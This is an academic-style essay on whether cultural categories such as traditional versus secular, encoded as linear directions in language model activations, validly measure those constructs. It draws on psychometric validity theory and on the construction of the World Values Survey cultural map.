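# Measurement validity of cultural categories represented as linear directions in language models

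## How a cultural category becomes a direction in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It represents the text as long lists of numbers, and many human concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers have applied this idea to culture and politics by collecting examples of "traditional" and "secular" text, or of liberal and conservative text, computing one direction from them and naming it after the category. They then use the direction as a scale to measure, for example, how traditional a text or model is, or to push the model's answers towards one end.

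The computation always returns a direction, even if that direction doesn't measure the category it is named after. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a given attribute.

### Activations and directions

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it with information from the token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) try to read people's birth years from activations in the open model Llama-2-7B. They use the activation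 at layer 8 on the last token of each person's name. Each of these activations contains 4,096 numbers.

An activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, also written as a list of 4,096 numbers. To find how far an activation h lies along a direction v, one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. The resulting number, v·h, is the projection of h on v (strictly, the projection times the length of v).

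Sociologists used this arithmetic before large language models existed. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) applied it to word embeddings, simpler models that give each word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting "woman" from "man" and "she" from "he", and averaging several such differences, gives a gender dimension on which any other word has a position. To check these positions, the researchers asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 everyday words, such as "steak", from very feminine to very masculine, and to give similar ratings for class and race. Across four embeddings, the positions correlated with the ratings at .78 to .90 for gender, .40 to .60 for class and .17 to .70 for race. The same method therefore gave a good scale for gender but, in one body of text, almost none for race. Even the gender scale measures what people associate with steak, not any attribute of the people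 who eat it.

Such work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses. It is false, because language models represent the days of the week on a circle and some numbers on a spiral. The weak form covers only some features and doesn't specify which, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test data.

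In one case from their survey, the accuracy of a linear readout depended on which feature it was trained to detect. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the board from its activations. A linear readout distinguished white stones from black with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, and "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 percent accuracy. The model had a clean linear representation of the board, but it encoded whose stones they were rather than their color, which the researchers had tried first. A cultural category could fail in the same way if the direction for "traditional" is mediocre and a nearby direction accurately represents something that nobody thought to name.

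Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why directions appear. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they use a simplified mathematical model to show that the next-token objective and the usual training algorithm together promote linear representations of concepts. Lee and colleagues point out that this proof covers only the last layer. But in experiments, including those on political perspective, readouts are clearest and steering is strongest in the middle layers.

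### From one pair of texts to a scale

The worked example comes from *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026), which steers three small open models along two axes of the long-running international World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The survey asks how important religion is in the respondent's life. Dang and colleagues turn that question into a dilemma in which an employee must support or oppose their company's proposal to replace religious holidays with elective ones.

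The researcher turns the dilemma into a contrast pair, two texts meant to differ only in the concept. Both describe the same situation, but one ends with the secular option (support the policy) and the other with the traditional option (oppose it). The researcher runs both through the model and records the activation at a chosen layer, a⁺ for the secular text and a⁻ for the traditional one.

Then comes the subtraction a⁺ − a⁻. On paired data, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, differencing cancels whatever the two texts share, so the company and the holidays drop out. Whatever differs stays in. Here that includes the secular answer, but also the word "support" against the word "oppose", and a change of policy against the status quo. A single pair cannot separate these, which is why researchers average over many:

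v = mean(a⁺ − a⁻)

Dang and colleagues average over 300 training scenarios set in families, workplaces and legal settings. If the secular option means "support" in some scenarios and "oppose" in others, the difference between the two answers tends to average out. If it means "support" in nearly all of them, the difference remains in the average, and v points partly towards agreement. When every pair has one text per pole, v equals the average activation of the secular texts minus that of the traditional texts, so it is called the difference-in-means direction.

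To score a new text, one records its activation and computes v·a. A higher number counts as more secular. (Dang and colleagues gauge the leaning of the model as a whole in another way, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two answers.) To steer the model, one adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

A positive α pushes h towards the secular pole and a negative α pushes it towards the traditional one. The score at that layer must then move, since v·h' = v·h + α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This would be true even for a random v. Only an experiment can show whether the model's answers move too, and whether anything else moves with them.

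### Trained probes

Averaging is one way to get a direction. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) lists three other families: methods that find the main lines of variation without using labels, methods that optimise a vector for its effect on the output, and probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a label, such as secular or traditional, from activations. Its weights, one per coordinate, also form a list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers often treat as the concept's direction.

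The difference in means and the probe's weights can differ. Suppose, in a made-up case with two coordinates, that the model represents secularity along (1, 0) and formality along (1, 1), and that the example texts vary in formality regardless of their pole. Formality then cancels in the difference in means, which is (1, 0). A probe is trained to tell the poles apart text by text, so its weights have to remove the effect of formality. The weights (1, −1) do so exactly, because their dot product with (1, 1) is zero. They are ideal for reading secularity from a text, but adding them as a steering vector also makes the model less formal, since (1, −1) equals two units of secularity minus one unit of formality. If the secular examples are more formal on average, however, the difference in means will include formality too.

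Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this geometry and measured its consequences with true and false statements. They built two directions from sentences about which country a city is in, one from a probe and one from the difference in means, then used each to make a model treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the probe's direction scored .13 and the difference in means scored .77, although both classified the vocabulary statements with similar accuracy. The gap nearly disappeared in the larger LLaMA-2-70B (.55 against .58), so the size of the gap depends on the model.

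A worse failure is possible. Emneby and colleagues split activation space into its independent lines of variation and derive the weight that a regression probe puts on each:

weight = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. When λ is zero, a direction along which activations barely vary can receive a very large weight from a small covariance, even if the model doesn't use that direction. In the birth-year experiment, the unpenalised probe estimated the year with the smallest error of any method. But when the researchers swapped the activation's component along that probe's direction between two people, the decade the model predicted was as far off target as with no intervention (a squared error of 13.7). A heavily penalised probe estimated the year less accurately, but swapping along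 its direction cut the squared error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised for its effect. The researchers fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 names, which favours the unpenalised one, but the same pattern appeared in a toy model for which they had enumerated every possible input up to eight tokens.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that the two lists, the difference in means and the probe's weights, are different kinds of mathematical object. Doubling every value of one coordinate doubles the difference in means there, while the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. The angle between a probe and a steering vector, which papers often report, therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

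### What each step takes for granted

Subtraction produces a line with two ends whether or not the category has two ends. Sometimes the examples explicitly assume that it does. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes country vectors that contrast a person from the country who holds some value with "someone with the opposite values". The opposite of a devout Catholic might be an atheist, a person who never thinks about religion, or a devout Hindu, and the prompt does not specify which. *The Geometry of Culture* acknowledges this problem for race, where its black–white dimension is one of several and Hispanic–white or Hispanic–black pairs would give others. "Western versus eastern" has the same problem because most of Africa and Latin America does not fit clearly at either end.

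A scale also assumes that people can be ordered between its two poles. Someone strongly drawn to both poles and someone drawn to neither may get the same middle score on v·a.

Deriving a direction from examples also assumes that the examples isolate the category. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) had a language model write pairs of individualist and collectivist reactions to the same situation, with instructions to keep wording, length, formality and perspective similar. The collectivist reaction can still be warmer or more dutiful than the individualist one. Nguyen and Leng illustrate the problem with "king" and "queen", which differ in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. Labels can also be imprecise. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that many statements labelled as belonging to one culture hold in several, such as the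 statement that tea is popular.

The last assumption is that the model encodes the category linearly. In that same study, a linear classifier identified the country behind a cultural statement, out of 22 classes, with a score of 53.2 percent, where chance would give 4.5. This clearly shows that the model has formed a representation of the country, but Lee and colleagues distinguish that finding from the claim that the model uses the representation to produce its output, which only an intervention can support.

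### Stereotype, template or structure in use

Suppose a direction named "traditional versus secular" sorts new texts well and shifts the model's answers. Three readings of it remain open.

The direction may capture a stereotype, a widely held belief about traditional people that differs from what they think and do. Models learn from text, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that internet text reflects what people say online more than what they do. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) measured how close occupations were to words for women in word embeddings, an older type of model. The share of women in each occupation accounted for 41 percent of the variation in closeness, and people's ratings of how stereotypically female the occupation is accounted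 for 66 percent. When one regression included both, only the ratings remained significant. A direction can therefore correlate well with the facts about a group because it captures a stereotype that correlates with those facts.

On another reading, the direction captures the template, meaning the wording, format and assumptions that the people who wrote the examples gave to each pole. Marks and Tegmark found an extreme case. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite direction. A "truth" direction from the first set would have labelled true sentences in the second set as false, and false ones as true. In the 70B model, the two sets shared a direction.

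The direction may also be structure that the model uses, so that moving an activation along it changes the output as a change in the concept should. Steering is the natural test of this, but successful steering does not show that the direction represents the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from text that had likely or unlikely endings but no truth value. It separated true from false statements poorly on several of their datasets. Yet adding it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations moved false vocabulary statements .70 of the way to true, perhaps because truth and likelihood were highly correlated (.95) in those statements.

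These three readings can all be correct at once. Calling the direction a "stereotype" is a claim about how it relates to people, calling it a "template" is a claim about the examples that produced it, and calling it a "structure" is a claim about its role in the model's computation. For example, a model that has learned from novels and news how a pious employee is supposed to talk may well use that stereotype to predict the employee's answer, and a researcher who shares the stereotype may write examples that pick it out.

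The category may not be a single attribute even among people. Dang and colleagues define the traditional pole by five survey markers: the importance of God, obedience and faith over independence in children, the view that abortion is never justifiable, national pride, and respect for authority. A patriotic atheist fits some of these and not others, as does a believer who wants abortion to be legal. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that binary dilemmas and country averages simplify human culture and hide the variation within a country. If the five markers do not tend to occur together among the people to whom the label applies, v is an average of several attributes under one name, even if it works well for reading and steering the model.

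## What psychometrics asks of a measure

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before they publish a psychological test. Some tests can be checked against an outcome. For example, an employer who hires people by how well they manipulate blocks can see whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. Tests of anxiety or traditional values have no such criterion, because no single observable fact settles how anxious a person is or how traditional their values are. The committee introduced the term construct validity for tests like these, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained what it requires in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

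### The network around a construct

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Researchers specify the attribute by stating the laws in which it occurs, such as "anxious people sweat more when they are threatened with failure". Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws a nomological network. The laws may be rough and statistical, and some may only connect one construct to another, but others must involve things people can observe, because otherwise no evidence could count against the construct.

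They give a made-up example. Scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their fraternity brothers (the correlation is .45) and think less efficiently under painful electric shocks (.55). If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with vocational aims and social class, but they hardly do. A researcher can then interpret X as a measure of anxiety with some confidence, though this interpretation is never proven.

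A predicted difference between groups can also be too large. Thurstone and Chave checked their scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale, but Cronbach and Meehl point out that a nearly perfect split would also have been a bad sign, because the two groups should overlap in their attitudes. Similarly, a "secular" direction that separates Swedish from Egyptian texts without any overlap is probably detecting the country, since some Swedes are devout and some Egyptians are secular.

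When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Suppose texts by regular churchgoers don't score as more traditional than other texts. The direction may measure something else, such as opposition to new policies, or churchgoing may have little to do with traditional values in that country. Cronbach and Meehl allow the researcher to revise the theory, but they then want new data to test the revision.

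People who use the construct must also accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same result may convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. Two researchers could disagree in this way about a "traditional" direction if one takes "traditional" to mean devout and the other takes it to mean deferential to authority.

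Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. An AI researcher who uses a psychological scale as the standard for judging a direction therefore can't assume that anyone has validated it.

### Separating the trait from the method

Any score depends partly on the method of measurement. In one set of ratings of teachers, intelligence correlated .63 with voice quality, presumably because raters who thought well of a teacher rated that teacher highly on everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. They require convergent validity, meaning that different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant validity,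 meaning that measures of different traits don't correlate too highly. Checking both takes at least two traits and two methods. The table of the resulting correlations is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The methods being compared should differ as much as possible. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. A difference-in-means direction and a probe direction computed from the same 300 dilemmas share the wording, the answer format and the assumptions of whoever wrote the dilemmas. Their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of formula. A more independent method would also use different examples.

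The following numbers are invented. A researcher builds a "secular" direction and an "individualist" direction with each of two methods. Method A takes the difference in means over workplace dilemmas with the answers "support" and "oppose". Method B trains a probe on first-person statements that annotators labelled. The researcher then scores the same new texts on all four directions and correlates the scores. The values in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between scores from two directions built the same way from separate samples of examples.

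| Invented correlations | Secular, A | Individualist, A | Secular, B | Individualist, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, A | (0.90) | | | |
| Individualist, A | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Secular, B | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Individualist, B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The two values of 0.30 are correlations between measures of the same axis by different methods. They show some convergence, since they are above zero and above the 0.15 for pairs that share neither axis nor method. But Campbell and Fiske also want a measure to correlate more with another measure of its own trait than with measures of other traits that use the same method. These measures don't meet that criterion, because the secular direction built from dilemmas correlates much more strongly with the individualist direction built from dilemmas (0.75) than with the other secular direction (0.30).

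The correlation between secularism and individualism is 0.75 when both are measured by the same method, but only 0.15 when the methods differ. If the 0.75 reflected a real tendency for secular texts to be more individualist, the correlation should not depend so much on the method.

A simple model shows how much of each score comes from the method. Suppose a score is the sum of an axis part, a method part and random error, that these parts are unrelated to each other, and that the two methods have nothing in common. Measures of the same axis by different methods then share only the axis part. Measures of different axes by the same method share the method part, plus whatever the two axes have in common, which the 0.15 estimates:

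axis share = 0.30

method share = 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60

error share = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10

Sixty percent of the variance in the "secular" scores comes from the method and 30 percent from the axis. A researcher who had used only method A and only the secular axis would have found a reliability of 0.90 and no sign of the method's effect. That effect could come from the answer format, if both the secular and the individualist answers are usually "support".

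Averaging the two secular scores would raise the axis share from 30 to 46 percent (0.30/0.65), because the method parts partly cancel. But even the 30 percent may be too high. If the same language model wrote the dilemmas and the statements, its recurring phrasing could raise both the 0.30 and the 0.15. The matrix also doesn't show which method is worse.

Real measures of people can look like this or worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated .63 to .78 with one another, but ratings of a trait correlated only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

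### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations with other measures can be evidence of validity, but they don't make the test valid.

This view differs from the network view if "traditional" is only a convenient summary. Suppose that religiosity, national pride and respect for authority tend to occur together for historical reasons, with no single attribute causing them, and that a direction predicts all of them well. Cronbach and Meehl could accept the direction as a measure of traditional values, since they allow a construct to be little more than a summary of things that occur together. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, it can't be valid for traditionalism,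 because there is no such attribute to cause the scores, though it could still be a useful index.

The views can also disagree when the attribute exists but something else causes the scores. A "traditional" direction might rank texts by how much they sound like pious characters in novels. If that stereotype is partly accurate, the scores will correlate with survey data on real people. The causal view still counts the direction as an invalid measure of people's values, because it measures the stereotype. On the network view, the claim that it measures those values stands until someone tests a case in which the stereotype and the values differ. Both views therefore give researchers reason to look for such cases.

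The causal definition also requires the researcher to say what has the attribute. The traditionalism of people in Egypt can affect an activation only indirectly, through what they and others have written about their lives. The traditionalism of the text being scored is a much more direct cause. The attribute could also be a disposition of the model itself.

Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to cause the score. To test this, one would vary how secular a text is, hold its tone and format fixed, and check whether the score changes. Steering alone doesn't show that the attribute causes the score, because it changes the activation directly and shows only how that affects the output.

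### Consequences and labels

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick gives the broadest definition of validity, as a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. The evidence includes what a test covers, how people arrive at their answers, how the scoring combines those answers, how far the results generalise, how they relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the test.

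He names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the attribute. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score also reliably reflects something else, such as reading ability in a history test. A measure can have both faults. For example, a "traditional" direction built only from religious dilemmas might miss respect for authority and also pick up formality.

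For Messick, whether a harmful consequence counts against a measure's validity depends on what caused it. Suppose a company steers its assistant towards "traditional" for users in some country, and the assistant becomes disagreeable because the direction partly encodes the word "oppose". That harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance, so it counts against the measure. If the direction is accurate and users don't want a more traditional assistant, the problem is the policy. Borsboom and colleagues define validity only by their two conditions, so for them neither outcome affects whether the measure is valid.

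Messick also includes the values implied by a construct's label. For example, the World Values Survey's label "secular-rational" suggests that people at the traditional end are less rational, which the survey's questions about God, abortion and national pride can't show.

### The tests applied to a direction

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to machine learning. They argue that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into a number. In one of their examples, US health systems used models to find patients who would benefit most from extra care, and measured need by the cost of a patient's care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black. A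 model like this can predict costs accurately and still be a poor measure of need.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, lists Messick's six aspects of validity, notes that practitioners are most familiar with the one about predicting outside criteria, and urges them to adopt the rest. Most of the tests for these aspects also apply to linear directions, with some changes.

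**Reliability.** Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whose measured effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. The equivalent check for a direction is to draw a fresh sample of contrast pairs and see whether it gives the same vector. Suppose the difference a⁺ − a⁻ for each pair is a fixed vector plus independent noise, and the noise has on average s times the squared length of the fixed vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions from separate samples of n pairs will then have a cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) of roughly

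1 / (1 + s/n)

If s is 50, the similarity is about 0.29 with 20 pairs and 0.86 with 300. One should also compare the two vectors' scores on the same texts, since vectors can differ mainly in ways that hardly affect scores. However, if the same person writes both samples in the same format, the template will carry over between them as reliably as the category does.

**Content coverage.** Examples for a "traditional" direction should cover all five markers that Dang and colleagues use to define that pole. Using the same number of examples for each marker may not weight the markers equally, because a marker that produces larger differences in activation contributes more to the average. People also seem to understand "traditional" in conflicting ways, and Jacobs and Wallach say that researchers measuring such a construct should state which understanding they are measuring.

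**Discrimination from other attributes.** A secular direction should not measure positive sentiment, formality or a neighbouring value such as individualism. Jacobs and Wallach say that two measures should correlate only as far as their constructs are related, so a researcher needs to state in advance how closely secularity and individualism should be related. By Cronbach and Meehl's bound, if the definition of secularity excludes formality but secular scores correlate .40 with it, at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the scores' reliable variance is irrelevant to secularity.

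**Prediction of outside criteria.** Jacobs and Wallach require the measure to predict something related to the construct that played no part in building it, so classifying new dilemmas from the same set doesn't count. One could score essays by people who have also answered a survey and check whether the scores predict how often the writers attend religious services. Agreement with another unvalidated measure can be falsely reassuring. Two tools that predict crime from arrest records will tend to agree even though arrests are a poor record of crime, and a direction may agree with a language model's ratings because both rely on the same stereotype.

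**Invariance across contexts.** Measurement invariance means that a measure relates to its construct in the same way in every group or context. A simple model of a score is

score = b + m × secularity + error

where b is the starting point and m is how much the score rises for each unit of secularity. In a questionnaire, each question has its own b and m. With directions, one can treat the scores of texts about each marker, such as religion or abortion, as the questions. Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance:

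- Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same construct in each group. If texts about abortion line up with the secular direction in English but not in Arabic, it fails.
- Metric invariance means that m is also the same for each question. One unit of secularity then moves the score equally in both languages, so researchers can compare differences within one language with differences within the other.
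- Scalar invariance means that b is the same too. Equally secular texts then get the same score on average, and researchers can compare the averages of the two languages.

Claims that one country or model is "more traditional" than another require scalar invariance. If Arabic texts score two points lower than equally secular English ones, the comparison will show a cultural difference that doesn't exist. Researchers dispute whether even the World Values Survey meets this standard across countries.

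### Probes checked against an outside judge

Researchers have started to apply these standards to language models, at first mostly to questionnaires that the models answer. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reviews studies in which the answers depended on the order and labels of the options, and shifted towards socially desirable ones when models could infer that they were being assessed. Another study found that personality measurements are more reliable and valid for larger models.

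Their own experiment tests whether a model's 0-to-9 rating of its state agrees with a probe for that state. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each probe is the difference in means between answers given under opposite instructions, such as to be sad or happy, with each coordinate rescaled by its variance. These axes are emotional, but researchers could run the same checks on a cultural direction.

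The first check used steering, with a separate language model as the judge. For each of 20 user messages, Martorell and Bianchi generated one reply steered up and one steered down on a concept such as happiness. The judge saw only the message and the two replies, in random order, and picked the reply that better expressed the concept. It was right 63 to 97 percent of the time depending on the model and concept, with a median of 82 percent, where guessing would give 50. This is better evidence than a shift in the probe's own score, because steering guarantees that shift.

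In the second check, they told the model to reply in the happiest or the least happy way possible, removed the instruction from the context and scored the new reply. The probe scored the happier reply higher. Scores differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was significant in 31. This check comes closer to the causal condition of Borsboom and colleagues, because the experimenters changed the expressed attribute and the score changed with it.

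Both checks mainly test convergence. The judge answered a question about one concept at a time, so a direction for general cheerfulness could pass as both "wellbeing" and "interest". Martorell and Bianchi also compared the probes with each other and found cosines from −0.45 to 0.54, with a median absolute value of 0.26, so the probes overlap but are not all the same direction.

Comparing the probes with the ratings works like a multitrait-multimethod matrix with four traits and two methods. A rating was more strongly associated with its own concept's probe than with any other in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The four ratings also correlated with one another (0.23 on average), while the four probes read at the same point did not (0.02). This looks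 like method variance in the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi also attribute the problem mainly to the ratings, because the probes had passed their checks. That is reasonable, but those checks were weakest at establishing that each probe measures only its own concept.

Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking the question changes the probe's score. The score differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no inner state, shifted the score just as much. They conclude that questions disturb the state itself. But the probe's baseline may instead shift whenever the model is about to answer with a number, which would be a failure of scalar invariance. They acknowledge that the probe's score at that position may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give.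 Distinguishing the two explanations would require a measure of the state that doesn't depend on the probe.

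## East–west and traditional–progressive as dimensions of human values

All the checks on a direction assume that there is an attribute to measure. Dang and colleagues took their two axes from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has conducted national surveys in about a hundred countries. Directions for "western versus eastern" draw on research into individualism and collectivism, and political directions assume that conservative views on different subjects go together. Social scientists have tested all three ideas on people, and the results depend heavily on whether they compare countries or individuals.

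### How the Inglehart–Welzel map is built

The map places each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values (a priority on security) to self-expression values. It comes from Inglehart and Baker (2000), *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, which used three waves of the survey covering 65 societies. Each axis is based on five survey items. *World Value Survey Data*, a note on the survey's variables, gives the wording of each item and its correlation with its axis across the 65 societies.

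| Traditional pole | Correlation | Survival pole | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | .91 | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say | .86 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | .88 | I am not very happy | .81 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | .78 | Homosexuality is never justifiable | .78 |
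| I am very proud of my nationality | .78 | I have not signed a petition and would not | .77 |
| More respect for authority would be good | .72 | You have to be very careful about trusting people | .56 |

These correlations are high partly because each item helps to make up its axis.

To build the axes, researchers first average the answers within each country, which leaves ten numbers per country. They then use factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying variables that could account for the correlations among many observed ones. With two factors, the model is

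z = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + remainder

Here z is a country's standardised average on one item, F₁ and F₂ are the country's positions on the two axes, and the loadings λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly the item depends on each axis. The two axes account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on the ten items.

Turning both axes by the same angle, and adjusting the loadings to match, gives exactly the same fit, so the factor model doesn't determine where the axes lie. The map uses varimax rotation, which picks the angle at which each item depends as far as possible on only one axis. But other angles have sensible interpretations too. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, report that rich societies tend to score high on both axes, and that communist rule left societies with more secular values and more survival values than their wealth would predict. If the axes were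 turned by 45 degrees, one would run roughly from poor countries to rich ones, and the other from formerly communist countries to countries that combine traditional with self-expression values, as many in Latin America do. The ten items support a two-dimensional pattern among countries, but "traditional versus secular-rational" is only one of many axes that could describe it.

Varimax keeps the axes at right angles, so the method makes them independent. But in the survey data that Dang and colleagues cite, countries' scores on the two axes correlate at .474. Researchers who expect a model to represent the axes as independent therefore expect a pattern that the country scores don't show.

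Calling the first axis "traditional" takes further judgment. Its five items represent a much larger set of attitudes that correlate with the axis across countries. According to *World Value Survey Data*, these include wanting to make one's parents proud (.83), believing in hell (.77), favouring limits on foreign goods (.63) and rarely discussing politics (.58). An index built from only the items on parents, foreign goods and discussing politics might rank countries in a fairly similar order, but few people would call it a measure of tradition.

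The survey's description of the axes also no longer matches the items. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first axis as the importance of religious doctrine and the second as people's autonomy from kinship obligations. Yet the first axis includes items on national pride and respect for authority, which are not religious doctrines, and none of the five survival items on the second axis mentions relatives.

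The item on children shows how scoring can create an opposition between values. Respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn. The index adds a point for each choice of faith or obedience and subtracts a point for each choice of independence or determination. A respondent who chooses only faith and independence from these four gets the same score as one who chooses none of them.

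### Patterns among countries and among people

A pattern among country averages need not hold among the people in any country. In this made-up example, three people in each of three countries have a score for religiosity and a score for national pride:

| Religiosity, pride | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Country B | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
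| Country C | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Across the country averages, religiosity and pride correlate perfectly (1.0), but within every country, the more religious people are less proud (−1.0). Inferring individual relationships from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. Pooling all nine people and ignoring their countries gives a correlation of .80, so even data on individuals can hide the pattern within countries.

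Suppose a researcher wants a model to write as a more traditional citizen of country B, and moves the model along the axis that fits the country averages. Starting from person 2, at (5, 5), the model moves towards a typical citizen of country C, at (8, 8), rather than towards the more religious citizen of country B, at (6, 4).

Real survey answers correlate much more strongly across country averages than across individuals. Inglehart and Welzel attribute the difference to random error. If two attitudes correlate .50 among people, and each question has a reliability of .40, the observed correlation will be .50 × .40 = .20. Averaging over a thousand people removes almost all of this error, which is a good reason to expect stronger correlations among averages, but it doesn't show that those correlations describe individuals. The made-up countries contain no random error, and the correlation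 among their averages still has the wrong sign.

Averaging also leaves in any error that a whole country shares. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, writes a person's answer as

answer = true attitude + country error + individual error

Country error can come from a poor translation or from a local habit of choosing extreme answers. If two populations are equally favourable towards something, but people in one tend to answer "strongly agree" and people in the other "agree", their averages on a scale from 1 to 4 could differ by almost a full point. When such habits affect many questions, they also raise the correlations between country averages. In a simulation by Sokolov, country error made the correlation between country averages twice as strong as the correlation between individuals' answers.

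### The dispute over comparing countries

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested whether answers to the survey's value questions relate to one another in the same way in different parts of the world. They examined both axes of the map, and a newer pair of indices for secular and emancipative values, using data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the scores are mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. Sokolov points out that their test of emancipative values covered only four of the ten cultural zones defined by the political scientist Christian Welzel, and included only one country from each of three of those zones.

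Sokolov then tested emancipative values in all ten zones. The index has twelve questions in four groups: autonomy (what children should learn), choice (divorce, abortion and homosexuality), equality (women's education, jobs and political leadership) and voice (free speech and a say in decisions). Welzel had analysed people from 95 countries together and found that almost all loadings were above .7. When Sokolov analysed the zones separately, every zone had at least one question whose loading was negative, below .3 or not significant. The index therefore failed even configural invariance, the weakest of the three levels. As with the made-up countries, pooling people across countries can produce a strong pattern that comes largely from differences between countries.

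Only the questions about choice, which cover abortion, homosexuality and divorce, passed, and they did so in a newer kind of test that tolerates small differences between countries. This result doesn't validate the map's axes, because the abortion question belongs to the traditional axis, the homosexuality question to the survival axis, and the divorce question to neither.

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, accept that individuals' answers to the questions correlate weakly, but argue that this doesn't make the index invalid, because they intend it to describe societies. They also reject the assumption that the index is reflective, meaning that an underlying attribute causes the answers. They consider it formative, meaning that the answers make up the attribute, much as rents and food prices make up a cost-of-living index. That index can be useful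 even if rents and food prices don't rise together.

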